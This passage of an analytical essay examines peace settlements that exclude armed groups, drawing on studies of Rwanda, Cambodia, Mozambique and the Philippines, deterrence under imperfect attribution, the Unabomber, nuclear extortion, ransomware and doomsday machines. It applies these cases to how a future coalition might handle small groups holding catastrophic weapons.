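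Rwanda is the worst of Stedman's cases. In August 1993, President Juvénal Habyarimana's government signed the Arusha Accords with the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a mostly Tutsi rebel army, to end a war that had killed about 10,000 people. The rebels vetoed any role in the new government for the CDR, a party of Hutu extremists, although the United States and France wanted to include it. The signatories hoped a strong UN force would neutralize the extremists, but the UN sent a weak one. In April 1994, Habyarimana agreed to install the new government, and assassins killed him that night. The CDR and the Presidential Guard then murdered most of the moderate Hutu politicians, and more than 800,000 Rwandans died in under three months.

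Stedman considers the CDR a total spoiler, and thinks the only hope was to protect the moderates and take away the extremists' ability to attack. He doesn't conclude from this case that everyone should be included, although it seems to support that conclusion strongly.

Cambodia's Khmer Rouge, which had killed nearly two million people during its three years in power, signed a peace agreement in 1991 and then refused to disarm. It demanded the expulsion of ethnic Vietnamese and the complete dismantling of the existing administration. The UN refused, held elections anyway in 1993 and moved its troops to protect them. China and Thailand, which had influence over the Khmer Rouge, supported the vote. The Khmer Rouge stepped up its attacks but never launched a full offensive against the elections, and it broke apart within a few years.

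The UN succeeded in holding Cambodia's 1993 election without the Khmer Rouge, but this made it dependent on the incumbent government, which lost the election and then used violence to get more power than its votes had earned. In 1997, the former incumbents drove out their coalition partner. Shutting out one party can therefore give the remaining parties more leverage over each other.

In Mozambique, the rebel movement RENAMO accepted a compromise, though many observers had doubted it would. It was so brutal that people called it the Khmer Rouge of Africa, and these observers wrongly inferred extreme aims from its terrible acts, as Abrahms describes. RENAMO's leader mostly wanted recognition as a legitimate politician. Italy provided $15 million to help turn the movement into a party, and neighbouring presidents agreed to meet him. When he tried to boycott the 1994 election, they warned him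 not to. RENAMO also had no diamonds or timber to pay for another war. It lost the election and took its seats in parliament.

If RENAMO had gone back to war, it would probably now be a standard example of a total spoiler. Stedman says he classified each group from evidence of its intentions at the time, but he already knew what each had done. He also has only five cases and calls his findings provisional. A coalition would have to classify a group beforehand and could easily get it wrong, as the RENAMO case shows.

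### Turning partners against each other

Extremists can wreck an agreement without doing much damage if they make its signatories distrust each other. Kydd and Walter's *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002) models a peace process between two sides, one of which has extremists who oppose it. When the extremists attack, the other side can't tell whether the moderates it is negotiating with were unable to stop the attack or chose not to.

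Attacks are most likely to derail a settlement when the moderates look strong. Suppose Israelis think there is a 70 per cent chance that a Palestinian leader sincerely wants peace. If he is strong, an attack will get through 10 per cent of the time when he is sincere and 60 per cent of the time when he isn't. A successful attack therefore lowers their estimate of the chance that he is sincere from 70 to 28 per cent. If he is weak, an attack will get through 50 per cent of the time when he is sincere and still 60 per cent when he isn't, so a successful attack lowers their estimate only to 66 per cent.

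In a 2006 article, Kydd and Walter apply this to the Oslo peace process between Israel and the Palestinians. Hamas attacked when the two sides were ratifying or carrying out agreements, and again before the Israeli elections of 1996 and 2001. Kydd and Walter think the attacks were especially effective after Yasser Arafat won the Palestinian election of 1996, because many Israelis then believed that he could stop Hamas if he wanted to.

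An attack that kills a few dozen people may be small in itself, but if it makes two great powers abandon a settlement, their coalition also loses the value of the settlement, a loss that can easily be left out of *D*. An attack has this effect only if one partner seems responsible for the attackers. If a faction based in China attacked the United States, for example, Americans might wonder whether the Chinese government had tolerated it. A faction that both governments were visibly hunting would cause less suspicion. Kydd and Walter recommend having third parties monitor and enforce agreements, so that each side has less need to guess at the other's intentions.

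### Does everyone have to be included?

Many writers on civil war have concluded that a lasting peace must include every armed group. Nilsson (2008), in *Partial Peace*, was the first to test this statistically. She thought the usual argument overlooked the fact that a government and a rebel group that sign an agreement know who has been left out, and can expect most of those groups to keep fighting. If they sign anyway, they must think the agreement is worth having despite the expected violence, so the violence shouldn't change their minds when it comes.

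Nilsson's data cover 82 peace agreements in 40 civil conflicts between 1989 and 2004. She counted an agreement as failed if fighting between the government and a rebel group killed at least 25 people in any later year. She applied this test in two ways, once to fighting among the signatories only and once to fighting by anyone who had been at war before the agreement. In Colombia, for example, the government made peace with a group called the EPL in 1991, while the larger FARC and ELN fought on. That peace lasted 13 years by the first measure but failed at once by the second.

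She also followed 84 pairs, each a government and one rebel group. She used a Cox proportional hazards model, which compares agreements or pairs that have been at peace for the same length of time and estimates how much a factor such as exclusion multiplies the risk that fighting resumes. The model accounts for other influences, including how deadly the conflict had been and whether peacekeepers were present. The 95 per cent ranges in the last column follow from her test statistics.

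| Comparison | Fighting that counts | Risk multiplied by | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements that left a group out, compared with all-inclusive ones | Among signatories | 0.75 | 0.4–1.4 |
| Agreements that left a group out, compared with all-inclusive ones | By anyone | 1.84 | 1.1–3.1 |
| Groups that had not signed, compared with groups that had | By that group | 2.00 | 1.3–3.1 |
| Signatories whose agreement left a group out, compared with other signatories | By that signatory | 1.14 | 0.5–2.6 |
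| Signatories while an outsider was fighting, compared with other signatories | By that signatory | 1.05 | 0.4–2.7 |

Leaving a group out of a settlement raised the overall risk of renewed violence by 84 per cent, and non-signatories were twice as likely to fight as signatories. But Nilsson found no significant evidence that exclusion made the signatories fight each other, even while the excluded groups were fighting.

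The Philippines fits this pattern, since the government fought some groups for years while keeping its promises to another. In 1996, it made peace with the Moro National Liberation Front, which had fought for the Muslim south. Two other groups, the Moro Islamic Liberation Front and Abu Sayyaf, kept fighting. A faction of the Moro National Liberation Front later took up arms too, but Nilsson considers that the organization itself kept its agreement.

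This seems to contradict Kydd and Walter, but the government had little reason to blame the National Liberation Front for attacks by its rivals. Nilsson's finding is also an average, so excluded groups may still have wrecked particular agreements.

The evidence that signatories are unaffected is also weaker than it appears. The ranges in the last two rows are consistent with a fighting outsider more than doubling the signatories' risk or more than halving it. The narrower range in the first row makes it unlikely that exclusion doubled the risk of fighting among signatories, but that range is based on only 29 failures.

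Nilsson's results for the outsiders depend partly on how she sets up the model. The 84 per cent increase is no longer statistically significant if she accounts for the number of warring parties differently, though it points in the same direction. She prefers her main version because an agreement in a two-party war includes everyone by definition. The doubled risk for non-signatories also loses significance once she accounts for whether the agreement shared power. She thinks this is because power-sharing is part of why signatories keep the peace. If so, her results support giving groups a share of power, since an invitation to sign might do little by itself. But governments may also share power mainly with groups they already expect to keep the peace.

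Nilsson counts any group that hasn't signed as excluded, whether the others shut it out or it refused to join. Groups that intend to keep fighting are less likely to sign, so the doubled risk partly reflects which groups stay out and doesn't measure how much a share in the settlement would have pacified them. She also can't tell whether a partial agreement is better than none, because her data cover only conflicts in which at least one group signed an agreement.

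### Who is able to fight

Most groups that get nothing never start a war. *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (Cederman, Wimmer and Min, 2010) examined whether political exclusion leads to rebellion, using data on every politically relevant ethnic group in the world from 1946 to 2005. Earlier research had disagreed on this question and had mostly used a list of minorities that had already mobilized. The 2010 study also included the groups in power and recorded how each group's access to the state changed over time.

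In "Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?", Cederman, Wimmer and Min found that ethnic groups were more likely to come into conflict with the government when they were excluded from state power, especially if they had recently lost it, when they had a greater capacity to mobilize, and when they had fought before. In a companion study, Wimmer, Cederman and Min found that states faced more armed rebellions if they excluded large parts of their population from power.

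A few hundred people would have very little capacity to mobilize in this sense. They might resent exclusion as much as a large ethnic group does, but they couldn't raise an army. Governments have safely ignored many tiny factions, but that is poor evidence that they could ignore one with a cheap catastrophic weapon, because such a weapon can make up for small numbers. The finding about lost power is also worrying for anyone planning a settlement of the long-term future, because people who now have a vote, or a government that others must consult, could lose that influence all at once.

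Including more groups causes problems too. Wimmer and colleagues also found that violent infighting becomes more likely when many competing elites share power. *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (Cunningham 2006) studies wars with several veto players, meaning parties that must approve a settlement before the war can end. When there are more veto players, there are fewer agreements that all of them will accept, and it is harder to know what each would settle for. Alliances shift, and each party has a reason to hold out for better terms until the others have signed.

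In *Barriers to Peace in Civil Wars*, a later book based on more than 200 wars, Cunningham found that a war with four veto players was nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as a war with two. Unanimous agreement is less likely when more parties must accept a settlement. If each party independently has a 70 per cent chance of accepting a draft, the chance that all accept it is 49 per cent with two parties and 24 per cent with four.

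The ability to keep fighting does not by itself win a group a share in a settlement. *It Takes Two* (Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan, 2009) argues that weak rebels hiding in remote areas can prolong a war because the government can't defeat them, but remain too weak to extract concessions. Strong rebels tend to fight shorter wars and win more. A government can tolerate a weak group for decades because the group does limited damage each year. If the same group had a catastrophic weapon, the coalition might no longer be able to tolerate it and might need its consent.

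### If one outsider could cause a catastrophe

Part of Nilsson's argument would still hold after this change. If the members of a coalition know that an excluded group has such a weapon, they can still weigh the risk before they sign. An attack they expected gives them no new reason to fight each other.

The argument wrongly assumes that peace among the signatories is enough to make a peace worth having. In the Philippines, the government could absorb the harm done by groups left out of the settlement. But if an excluded group could kill most of the population, or permanently prevent people from leaving Earth, the signatories might keep every promise to each other and still lose most of what the settlement had divided among them.

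Cheap destructive capability can reverse the case for leaving a group out. Suppose including a group would cost the coalition 5, while leaving it out would lead to a small war costing 3. The coalition does better to leave it out. But if the excluded group instead had a 10 per cent chance of causing a loss of 80, the expected loss would be 8, and the coalition should include the group if doing so would remove the danger. If inclusion would only reduce the chance of an attack, the coalition might do better to spend the 5 on defence. Including a total spoiler might not reduce the chance at all.

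Nilsson's data can't show what happens in such cases. A conflict that restarts with 25 deaths counts the same as one that restarts with many thousands. The excluded groups she studies are rebels that had already fought the government, whereas the CDR came from within Rwanda's regime, so she would not count it as an excluded group. She also points out that parties may never sign an agreement if its prospects look bleak enough, so the most dangerous outsiders may be missing from her data because they prevented an agreement.

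In Rwanda, the signatories knew the extremists were dangerous but badly misjudged the risk, relying on a UN force that never had the strength to stop them. Signatories who underestimate an ordinary rebel group can usually send more troops the following year, but they may have no chance to correct a mistake about a catastrophic weapon. Rwanda is an imperfect parallel, because the CDR had allies in the army and militias that could kill across the whole country, and a few hundred people with simple weapons could not have done the same.

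A longer settlement also gives excluded groups more time to attack. Nilsson observed agreements for at most fifteen years. If an excluded group had a constant 1 per cent chance of attacking each year, the chance of at least one attack would be 14 per cent over fifteen years but more than 99 per cent over five hundred. Ordinary peace agreements don't have to exclude anyone for that long. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front, which the 1996 agreement left out, signed its own agreement with the Philippine government in 2014. A constitution that nobody can amend would rule out such late entry, so its drafters would have to count the risk from outsiders over its whole life.

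## Threats from people who cannot be identified

The Philippine government was able to fight the Moro Islamic Liberation Front for decades, and then make peace with it in 2014, because it knew who the group's leaders were. A group with a catastrophic weapon may prefer to stay hidden, since a coalition can't punish people it can't find. In the earlier Nash example, a group that escaped retaliation kept its whole share of 19.

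That figure assumes the group can bargain from hiding, which is much harder than attacking from hiding. Unlike someone who only wants to attack, an unidentified group that wants to bargain has to convince the coalition that the weapon exists and that the sender speaks for whoever controls the weapon. It must then collect what it asked for without being traced, and promise to stop even though nobody could enforce the promise.

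### When the victim has to guess

Hiding protects an attacker only partly, because a victim who isn't sure who attacked may still retaliate against a likely suspect. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this with one defender and several potential attackers, at most one of whom gets a chance to attack. The defender sees only a signal, such as the location of a server or the style of malicious code, that is more likely after some attacks than after others. The defender can therefore miss an attack, think one happened when none did, or blame the wrong party.

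The defender gains by retaliating against the guilty party and loses by retaliating against an innocent one. If the gain is 1 and the loss is 3, it retaliates only when it is at least 75 per cent sure who attacked. Each attacker weighs what it would gain from an attack against how much the attack would raise its own chance of facing retaliation.

The defender's guess also depends on what it already thinks of each suspect. If one suspect starts attacking more often, the defender blames it for more of the unclear cases and the others for fewer. The others then run less risk, so they attack more often too. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was easy to blame because it had already hacked Sony Pictures.

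An unknown group of a few hundred people can escape identification because suspicion for its attacks can fall on any more notorious group. Baliga and colleagues therefore criticize the American decision in 2018 to concentrate on China and Russia. Ignoring minor attackers encourages them, and their attacks make Chinese and Russian ones harder to identify.

Better detection can make things worse. In one example, Israel and Saudi Arabia are equally likely to get a chance to attack Iran. Iran then improves its sensors so that it never misses an Israeli attack, but the Israeli attacks it used to miss now look like Saudi ones.

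| What Iran sees | Israeli attack, old sensors | Israeli attack, new sensors | Saudi attack, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Signs of Israel | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Signs of Saudi Arabia | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With the old sensors, Israel takes 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50 per cent. When Iran sees signs of an Israeli attack, it can be 76 per cent sure that Israel is guilty, just above the 75 per cent it needs to retaliate. When it sees signs of a Saudi attack, it can be certain that Saudi Arabia is guilty. Iran retaliates in both cases, and this deters the attacks from which the attackers would have gained least.

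With the new sensors, evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia is usually caused by Israel, so Iran stops retaliating when it sees such evidence. Saudi Arabia then risks nothing by attacking and does so whenever it can. This makes evidence pointing to Israel less reliable too, and Iran's confidence in it falls to about 62 per cent. Iran then stops retaliating altogether, and both countries attack at every opportunity.

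A similar effect can occur with a single attacker. Suppose American analysts discover a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. When an attack comes from a North Korean server without that code, they now hesitate where they would once have retaliated. In Baliga and colleagues' example, this raises the rate of attack from a quarter of opportunities to a third.

Better detection helps if the defender can identify who carried out the newly detected attacks, or if its ability to detect attacks improves independently of its ability to identify attackers. Fewer false alarms always help. Before a coalition that wants to deter small groups buys more sensors for pathogens or malicious software, it therefore has to ask whether it could trace the extra alarms to an attacker.

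Wrong guesses about who attacked could also endanger the coalition. In 1998, the United States blamed Iraq for a series of intrusions into its military computers and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. A faction's attack that looked like the work of a coalition member might break up the settlement in the way Kydd and Walter describe.

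In *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, Blagden (2020) is less worried about the worst attacks because he argues that as attacks become more severe, victims become more determined to punish them and fewer suspects have the skill to carry them out. The point about skill depends on severe attacks being difficult. If destruction becomes easy, the list of suspects grows even for severe attacks.

Baliga and colleagues model attackers who gain from the attack itself, as a spy gains from stolen plans. An excluded group gains only if somebody responds with a concession.

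### Why cyber operations coerce poorly

*The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2017) argues that coercion in cyberspace requires attribution to work. The victim has to connect the harm to somebody's demand before it can change its behaviour, and an unexplained outage might be an accident. This makes cyberattacks less useful to a weak and hidden coercer than they would seem, given that they are cheap and hard to trace. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts and incompetent engineers. It was effective sabotage, but it could not have persuaded Iran to do anything while it remained secret.

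Erica Lonergan, formerly Borghard, returned to the subject with Poznansky in *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?* (2023). They think assurance is perhaps the hardest part of any coercive threat to get right. Cyber operations also do fairly little damage, and victims can often reverse it. If the attacker describes the attack beforehand, the victim can fix the software flaw the attacker meant to use.

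As a partial solution, an essay in War on the Rocks proposes using up one technique as a demonstration. This hints at what else the attacker has, and sacrificing something expensive shows resolve. It works only for a group with several techniques. Even then, as Borghard and Lonergan note in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, a capability may not exist when the attacker wants it, and its effects are uncertain.

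Lonergan and Poznansky add that bombing and economic sanctions also usually fail to coerce. States keep trying cyber coercion despite its poor record because they lack better options, and a faction with no army has fewer options than any state. These arguments mostly concern states that want other states to change their policies. Criminals who want money have done much better, as ransomware shows.

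### The Unabomber

Between 1978 and 1995, Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor who lived in a cabin in Montana, killed three people and injured 23 with homemade bombs. The FBI, which did not know who he was, called him the Unabomber. In 1995, he offered to stop killing people if a major newspaper published his 35,000-word essay against industrial society.

Kaczynski had solved most of an anonymous bargainer's problems. His bombs had proved his capability. In 1993 he sent the *New York Times* a nine-digit number so that its editors could tell his later letters from fakes. He demanded the publication of an essay, so he had nothing to collect and could check that a newspaper had complied by buying a copy. When the magazine *Penthouse* offered to print the essay, he replied that he would then reserve the right to plant one more lethal bomb, because he wanted a more respectable publisher.

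The *Washington Post* printed the essay on September 19, 1995, and the *New York Times* shared the cost. The attorney general and the director of the FBI had recommended publishing it, partly because they hoped a reader would recognize the author. Kaczynski's sister-in-law, Linda Patrik, already suspected him. After she and his brother David read the essay, David compared it with old letters and went to the FBI through a lawyer. Agents arrested Kaczynski on April 3, 1996.

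Kaczynski sent no bombs after his manifesto was published, but agents found a finished one in his cabin. No one knows whether he would have kept his promise. He had also demanded space for a shorter statement in each of the following three years. This was the only part of his demand that resembled a continuing share, and he was in jail before the first statement was due.

Ted Kaczynski was caught after his family recognized his writing in the long essay he used to explain what he wanted. He might have stayed free if he had asked for cash instead, although collecting it could also have exposed him. A faction that asks for a share of the future on behalf of unusual values would also risk being identified by its demand, because few people hold those values and most who do have probably discussed them with somebody.

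### Nuclear extortion letters

In October 1970, a fourteen-year-old boy sent the police in Orlando, Florida, a letter claiming that he had a hydrogen bomb and demanding $1 million and safe passage out of the country. He enclosed a drawing that looked plausible to an Air Force weapons officer, and federal officials could not completely rule out that nuclear material had gone missing.

A few years later, someone threatened to destroy part of Boston unless he received $200,000. The FBI left a package where he had asked for it, but nobody collected it. The government's response was disorganized, so it created the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, a group of scientists who look for hidden bombs. By the late 1990s, the team had heard of more than a hundred threats and had searched in about thirty cases, never finding a bomb.

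From the late 1970s, specialists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory helped decide which threatening letters to take seriously. They considered whether the device could work, whether the sender could plausibly have obtained the materials and carried out the plan, and whether his language suggested he meant it. They had to make these judgments from a few pages of text, often with a deadline.

Blair and Brewer (1977), in *The Terrorist Threat to World Nuclear Programs*, thought policy should aim to stop terrorists from acquiring "a real or apparent nuclear weapon capability". They complained that governments were preoccupied with home-made bombs and had neglected their own existing weapons. Intruders who took over a missile control centre, for example, might appear able to launch missiles whether or not they could. An apparent capability can win concessions as well as a real one because the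 victim decides what to concede based on what it believes.

Hoaxers reduce how much a group with a real weapon can demand. Suppose one threatening letter in 200 comes from a group with a weapon, and that every such group and one hoaxer in 20 can supply a convincing drawing of one. A letter with a convincing drawing then has about a 9 per cent chance of being genuine. If a real attack would cost the coalition 40, and payment would certainly prevent it, the coalition should pay less than 4. Because it cannot tell the two apart, it should pay the hoaxer as much as the real group, and once it pays anybody it can expect more letters. Jenkins (1979), in *The Consequences of Nuclear Terrorism*, expected that even one credible threat, if it became public, would inspire several phony ones.

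A real group has to send something that hoaxers can't. In January 1979, the manager of a nuclear fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, received a demand for $100,000 along with a sample of uranium powder. The sample proved that the sender had uranium, but it also pointed to the small number of people who could have taken it from the plant. Within days, the FBI arrested a contractor's employee. (The uranium was not enriched enough for a bomb, and he had threatened only to scatter it.)

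Jenkins also asks what a group could demand with a nuclear bomb. Threatening thousands of people to free a few prisoners seems out of proportion, and no government will agree to abolish itself. A government has little reason to concede if the group will keep the bomb afterward. But if the group gives up the bomb, it can't enforce the deal, particularly if it demanded a change of policy. He expects that a government facing a credible threat might make limited concessions, perhaps only to delay an attack while it learned more about the terrorists. The FBI similarly used the publication of the Unabomber's essay to help identify him.

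### Ransomware

Ransomware is the only large market in anonymous coercion. Criminals break into an organization's computers, encrypt its files and demand payment for the key, usually in cryptocurrency. Most gangs now also steal a copy of the data and threaten to publish it.

Encrypting a victim's files solves several bargaining problems for an anonymous gang. The gang typically offers to decrypt one or two files for free, which proves that it has a working key. Since nobody else has one, this also proves that the victim is negotiating with the right people. The victim can pay quickly and privately, and the gang needs no territory or bank account to receive the money.

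Collecting a ransom is still risky. In 2021, Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, paid about 75 bitcoin to a gang called DarkSide. Every bitcoin transfer appears on a public ledger, and American investigators followed the payment and recovered nearly 64 bitcoin. Members of many such gangs live in Russia, which seldom arrests them, so they have a government's protection as well as anonymity.

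Ransomware gangs stay anonymous and rely instead on the reputation they build under a name such as LockBit. They run help desks for victims and have a reason to hand over working decryption keys, because future victims won't pay a gang that cheats.

Ransomware extortion has worked less well over time. Coveware, a company that negotiates with gangs for victims, reported that the share of victims it dealt with who paid fell from 85 per cent at the start of 2019 to 23 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. When the gang had stolen data without encrypting it, 19 per cent paid. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, put total payments at about $1.25 billion in 2023 and between $800 million and $900 million in each of the next two years. Coveware sees only its own cases, and Chainalysis can count only payments to addresses it has linked to gangs. Better backups probably explain much of the decline,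 since a company that can restore its files doesn't need to buy the decryption key.

A victim can test a decryption key within minutes but can never confirm that no copy of the stolen data survives, so a promise to delete the data is a much weaker assurance than a key. When police from several countries took over LockBit's servers in February 2024, they found data from victims who had paid to have it deleted. AI can make such attacks cheaper, but it doesn't make it any easier for victims to check that their data has been deleted.

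The same month, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth that handles billions of American medical transactions a year. Pharmacies could not process prescriptions normally, and hospitals went without payment for weeks. UnitedHealth paid $22 million in bitcoin to a gang called ALPHV, which supplied the software and ran the negotiations. A partner, known as an affiliate, did the hacking. ALPHV kept the whole payment, put up a fake notice that the police had seized its website, and vanished. The affiliate complained publicly that it had received nothing and still had the data. In April, a gang called RansomHub demanded a second payment and posted samples of patients' records. The breach affected about 190 million people.

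UnitedHealth had paid ALPHV, which did not control everyone who had a copy of the data. ALPHV had little reason to behave better for the sake of its reputation, because the FBI had disrupted its operations two months earlier and it could not expect many more payments this large. A gang would be foolish to ruin its name for $22 million if it expected to earn another $50 million under that name, but not if it expected to earn only $5 million.

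An excluded group's position is closer to that of ALPHV at the end of its operation. It wants one enormous concession and has no future targets who would need to trust it. Anonymous extortion works mainly because the extortionist has a reputation for keeping promises, but that reputation can't assure a target when one deal is worth more to the extortionist than all later deals combined.

### What a coalition can give to nobody in particular

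Anonymous groups have obtained money through threats, and the Unabomber obtained publicity. A hidden group might also get the coalition to stop doing something, and could check compliance from a distance. But a lasting share needs a recipient, so a group would find it hard to collect one while staying hidden.

The coalition could assign a star to a cryptographic key instead of a person, just as a victim sends bitcoin to an address. However, a criminal can eventually spend bitcoin among millions of other people, whereas whoever turned up to use the star would reveal who held the key. A vote on later decisions might be easier to use anonymously, though each vote would give the coalition another chance to trace the voter. The group's members would have to stay hidden for as long as their share lasted, or rely on a promise that nobody would punish them for how they got it.

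One reply is that the group may not want to own anything. If its members care about a cause, a change of policy could give them all they want. For example, the coalition could write into its constitution a ban on creating suffering minds, or a rule that one galaxy must stay untouched. No member would have to come forward to receive anything, so the group could remain anonymous forever.

Blagden's argument creates a difficulty for this reply. He points out that a coercer must reveal what it values to demand it, and that a victim can threaten those interests without knowing who the coercer is. If an anonymous group demands that one galaxy stay untouched, the coalition can announce that it will settle two more in response to any attack. The coalition can then retaliate without identifying the group, so anonymity no longer protects the group from retaliation.

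The coalition might not want to carry out such a threat. Blagden acknowledges that this kind of punishment also falls on innocent parties with the same interests, which could bring moral condemnation and political trouble. People who had argued peacefully for untouched galaxies would suffer for a threat they had no part in. Their opponents could send the threat themselves to discredit the cause, much as Russian hackers used North Korean addresses. And if the cause is to prevent suffering, a coalition that punished an attack by creating more suffering would commit an atrocity.

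Enforcement is the other difficulty, as Jenkins saw. A government can repeal a policy once the danger has passed. English law has a similar problem with trusts. It generally refuses to enforce a private trust for a purpose, such as maintaining a monument, when there is no beneficiary who could go to court if the trustees ignored it. Charitable trusts also serve purposes, but the attorney general can enforce them. A hidden group could enforce a policy itself only by keeping its weapon, and the coalition would then have gained very little safety.

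AI systems that enforce a constitution could do the attorney general's job. If they would reliably protect an untouched galaxy for millions of years, the group that asked for it would not need a representative. This reply works for a demand that the group can state completely in advance and that someone else can check. It is less convincing for a demand to prevent suffering, because someone would later have to decide which minds suffer, and a group that never identified itself would have no say in that decision.

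## Threats that would also destroy those who make them

A group that threatens to start a pandemic also threatens its own members, because hiding from the police won't protect them from infection.

Suppose the pie is again 100, the coalition would lose 90 in a pandemic, and everything the group's members have, including their lives, is worth 1 on the same scale. Under the formula for threat value, (*D* − *k*)/2, the group gets 44.5. Its members would lose everything if they carried out the threat, but everything a few hundred people have is very little compared with what a whole civilization has.

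Suppose the coalition refuses the group's demand. Releasing the pandemic would take the group from 0 to −1. If its members value their own survival, they will do nothing, which would leave them without galaxies but alive.

The formula gives the group leverage because in an attack it would lose only 1, while the coalition would lose 90. But if the coalition refused, the group would lose 1 by attacking and gain nothing, so it would have no reason to attack. The coalition can work this out before it refuses, so the threat is credible only if the group can bind itself in advance to carry it out, as Nash assumed.

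The formula can go wrong even when it gives death its proper weight. In these examples, *k* is the share of the pie, in percent, that would make up for the loss. If the members would not die for any share, *k* is more than 100 and the formula rightly gives them nothing. The value of *k* is 1 only if they would willingly die to win slightly more than a hundredth of the future for their cause. But even then they have no reason to attack after a refusal, because dying would win their cause nothing.

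The coalition can't be certain that the members think this way. If it sees a 2 per cent chance that they would attack after a refusal, and payment would remove the danger, it should concede up to 1.8. That is far below 44.5 but still enormous for a few hundred people. So the group would gain a lot by making its threat even slightly more believable.

### Leaving something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued in 1980), Schelling proposed a solution he called "the threat that leaves something to chance", which is the basis of brinkmanship. In his best-known illustration, two climbers share a rope near the edge of a cliff. If one threatens to jump, the other won't believe him, since both would die. But the climber making the threat can move closer to the edge, where he might slip.

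Suppose the group demands 5 and can maintain a risk of a pandemic until one side gives in. The coalition would lose 90 in a pandemic, so it should give in once the risk exceeds about 5.6 per cent, where its expected loss equals the demand. The group would gain 5 if it won and lose only 1 in a pandemic, so it would accept a risk of up to 83 per cent. People who would never choose certain death might sensibly accept a 6 per cent chance of it. Schelling's method could therefore give the group a good part of the leverage that the formula predicts.

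But the group needs a danger that it can raise and lower in view of the coalition. The second climber can see how close the first is to the edge, and the danger passes when the first steps back. Before a pandemic begins, the risk depends on what happens in a place the coalition can't see, so the coalition can't tell a risk of 6 per cent from no risk. If the group let the coalition look, the coalition could seize the place. Once the pandemic begins, the group can't stop it.

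The danger would also continue while the two sides talked. If the chance of a catastrophic accident were 1 per cent each month, the chance of one during two years of negotiations would be 21 per cent.

### Automatic release

The group could also try to give up the choice of whether to carry out its threat. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, described the extreme version in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). Air Force Magazine reprinted the passage as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He imagined that for perhaps $10 billion, the United States could bury a device that would destroy all human life. A computer would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. Nobody could then doubt that attacking the United States would be fatal to the attacker.

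Kahn invented the doomsday machine to show what was wrong with relying on automatic, total retaliation. According to a Hudson Institute summary of his work, he thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. The machine fails badly on control because, if deterrence failed once for any reason, it would kill everyone and nobody could intervene. Kahn had worried that some colonel would read about the machine and ask for one, but everybody he discussed it with rejected the idea.

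He thought the superpowers would refuse to build one mainly because both were status quo powers. Both had a lot to lose, and the Soviet Union also expected to gain more without running excessive risks. This reason is much weaker for a group that is about to get nothing.

Kahn also described a version closer to what an excluded group would need. The United States would publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union, and the machine would blow up the world if it detected a violation. He expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine, and he thought the first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side's. Excluded groups could face the same problem. If one group used its device to demand that a galaxy stay empty and another used its device to demand that people settle it, no agreement could satisfy both.

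The nearest real case is Perimeter, a Soviet system that began operating in 1985. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) explains how it worked, relying mainly on a few former Soviet officials. A senior official had to switch it on during a crisis. It then monitored Soviet soil for signs of nuclear explosions and checked whether it still had a link to the General Staff. If the link was dead, it passed the authority to launch to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker.

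Perimeter was therefore less automatic than Kahn's machine, and the Soviet high command had rejected earlier designs that needed no human. Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who helped build Perimeter, told Thompson he could not say whether he would push the button. The person in the bunker faces the same choice as a group whose demand has been refused, because in both cases the attack can no longer save anything.

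The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret from the United States, and even from its own arms negotiators, so the system could not deter an American attack. It did this partly because it feared the Americans would learn how to disable Perimeter, but Thompson's sources say the system's main purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders. If they knew that someone could retaliate after their deaths, they would feel less pressure to launch at the first ambiguous radar signal. The United States had aircraft constantly in the air that could order a counterattack, and Thompson explained in an interview with KPBS (2009) that it told the Soviets about them to deter an attack.

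Some experimental evidence suggests that automation makes a threat more believable. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO not to help. Some respondents read an ambiguous threat, others an explicit nuclear one, and in some versions a machine would carry out the launch. Explicit threats were more credible and effective than ambiguous ones. All three studies also found some evidence that automation helps, though the authors call it somewhat inconsistent. Automated threats also increased public support for military spending compared with ambiguous ones.

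These respondents were judging a country known to have thousands of nuclear weapons. A hidden group would have to prove that it had both a weapon and a device that would release it, without letting the coalition seize them.

The group also has to decide who can switch the device off. If its members can, the coalition will expect them to do so even if the coalition refuses the demand, but if nobody can, the coalition gains nothing by giving in. The device would have to switch itself off only when the coalition complied and switch itself back on if the coalition later broke the deal, and it would have to detect both correctly for as long as the share lasted. With a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm each year, it would have about a 63 per cent chance of going off by mistake within a thousand years.

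### Seeming mad

A small group can acquire a reputation for irrationality more easily than a doomsday device. The coalition could learn of that reputation long before signing a settlement, and the group's members would remain free to call off the attack. Schwartz and Horowitz include a leader's madness among the factors that scholars have thought might make nuclear threats credible.

But madness, like a massacre of civilians, also makes the group's promises harder to believe, so the coalition might be willing to concede less than before. The coalition would also have a much stronger reason to hunt the group down.

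The group needs a reputation for being willing to die to punish a refusal and for keeping its bargains. Some vengeful people are like this. But revenge is a strange motive for starting a pandemic, since most of the victims would have had no part in the refusal, and some would have sympathized with the group.

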